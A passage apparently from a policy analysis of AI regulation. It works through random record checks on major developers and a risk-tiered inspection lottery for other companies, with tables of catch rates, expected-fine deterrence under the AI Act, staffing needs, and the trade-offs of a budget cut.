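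The random checks take 160 of the 500 days. To prevent tampering, the developer could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list of records each month, before the draw. It could not delete a record from the list after learning that inspectors had chosen it. If it could not produce a chosen record, inspectors would count that as a violation, since the developer would otherwise have a reason to withhold the worst ones. These measures would not reveal an incident that the developer never recorded, so inspectors would also compare the list with staff interviews and computing use.

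For the other companies, the regulator has capacity for 300 ten-day inspections. It sorts the companies into three risk tiers and runs a weighted lottery. The last two columns are based on the assumptions that violations are more common in the riskier tiers and that inspectors catch 80 per cent of violations.

| Tier | Companies | Yearly chance of inspection | Inspections | Companies in violation (per cent) | Violators caught |
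|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 0.40 | 120 | 30 | 29 |
| Middle | 900 | 0.12 | 108 | 15 | 13 |
| Low | 1,800 | 0.04 | 72 | 5 | 3 |

The lottery catches about 45 violators a year, compared with 25 for a uniform draw. Inspecting all 300 companies in the high tier would catch 72 violators, but the other 2,700 companies would face no risk of inspection, and the regulator could not tell whether its tiers were right. If the low tier had as many violators as the middle one, the lottery's 72 inspections in the low tier would probably reveal it within a year or two.

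The chance of inspection in the low tier may still be too small to deter violations. For breaches of most high-risk duties, the AI Act caps a small company's fine at 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which is €300,000 for a company with a turnover of €10m. At a 0.04 chance of inspection, the expected fine is at most €9,600, compared with up to €96,000 in the high tier. The low-tier fine would not deter a company that saved €20,000 by skipping the required checks. In that tier, the lottery is therefore more useful for measuring violations than for preventing them, unless companies also fear an order to withdraw their product.

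The whole plan takes 9,000 inspector-days a year, or 45 inspectors working 200 days each, not counting lawyers, managers and technical staff. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk industries and concludes that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. It recommends that governments take a direct part in the most sensitive model tests and let private auditors do more of the governance and security work under public oversight. Using private auditors this way would leave more of the regulator's own inspectors for the lottery.

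If the regulator lost a tenth of its budget, it would have to save 900 days. It could save exactly that by dropping the random checks of commitments and records at all twelve developers, but each developer would then know that most of its lesser promises were safe to break. It could instead cut lottery inspections from 300 to 210, which would lower the average company's yearly chance of inspection from 10 to 7 per cent. The second cut is probably better, because it weakens the threat to the smaller companies without removing it and leaves the checks on the most dangerous companies intact.
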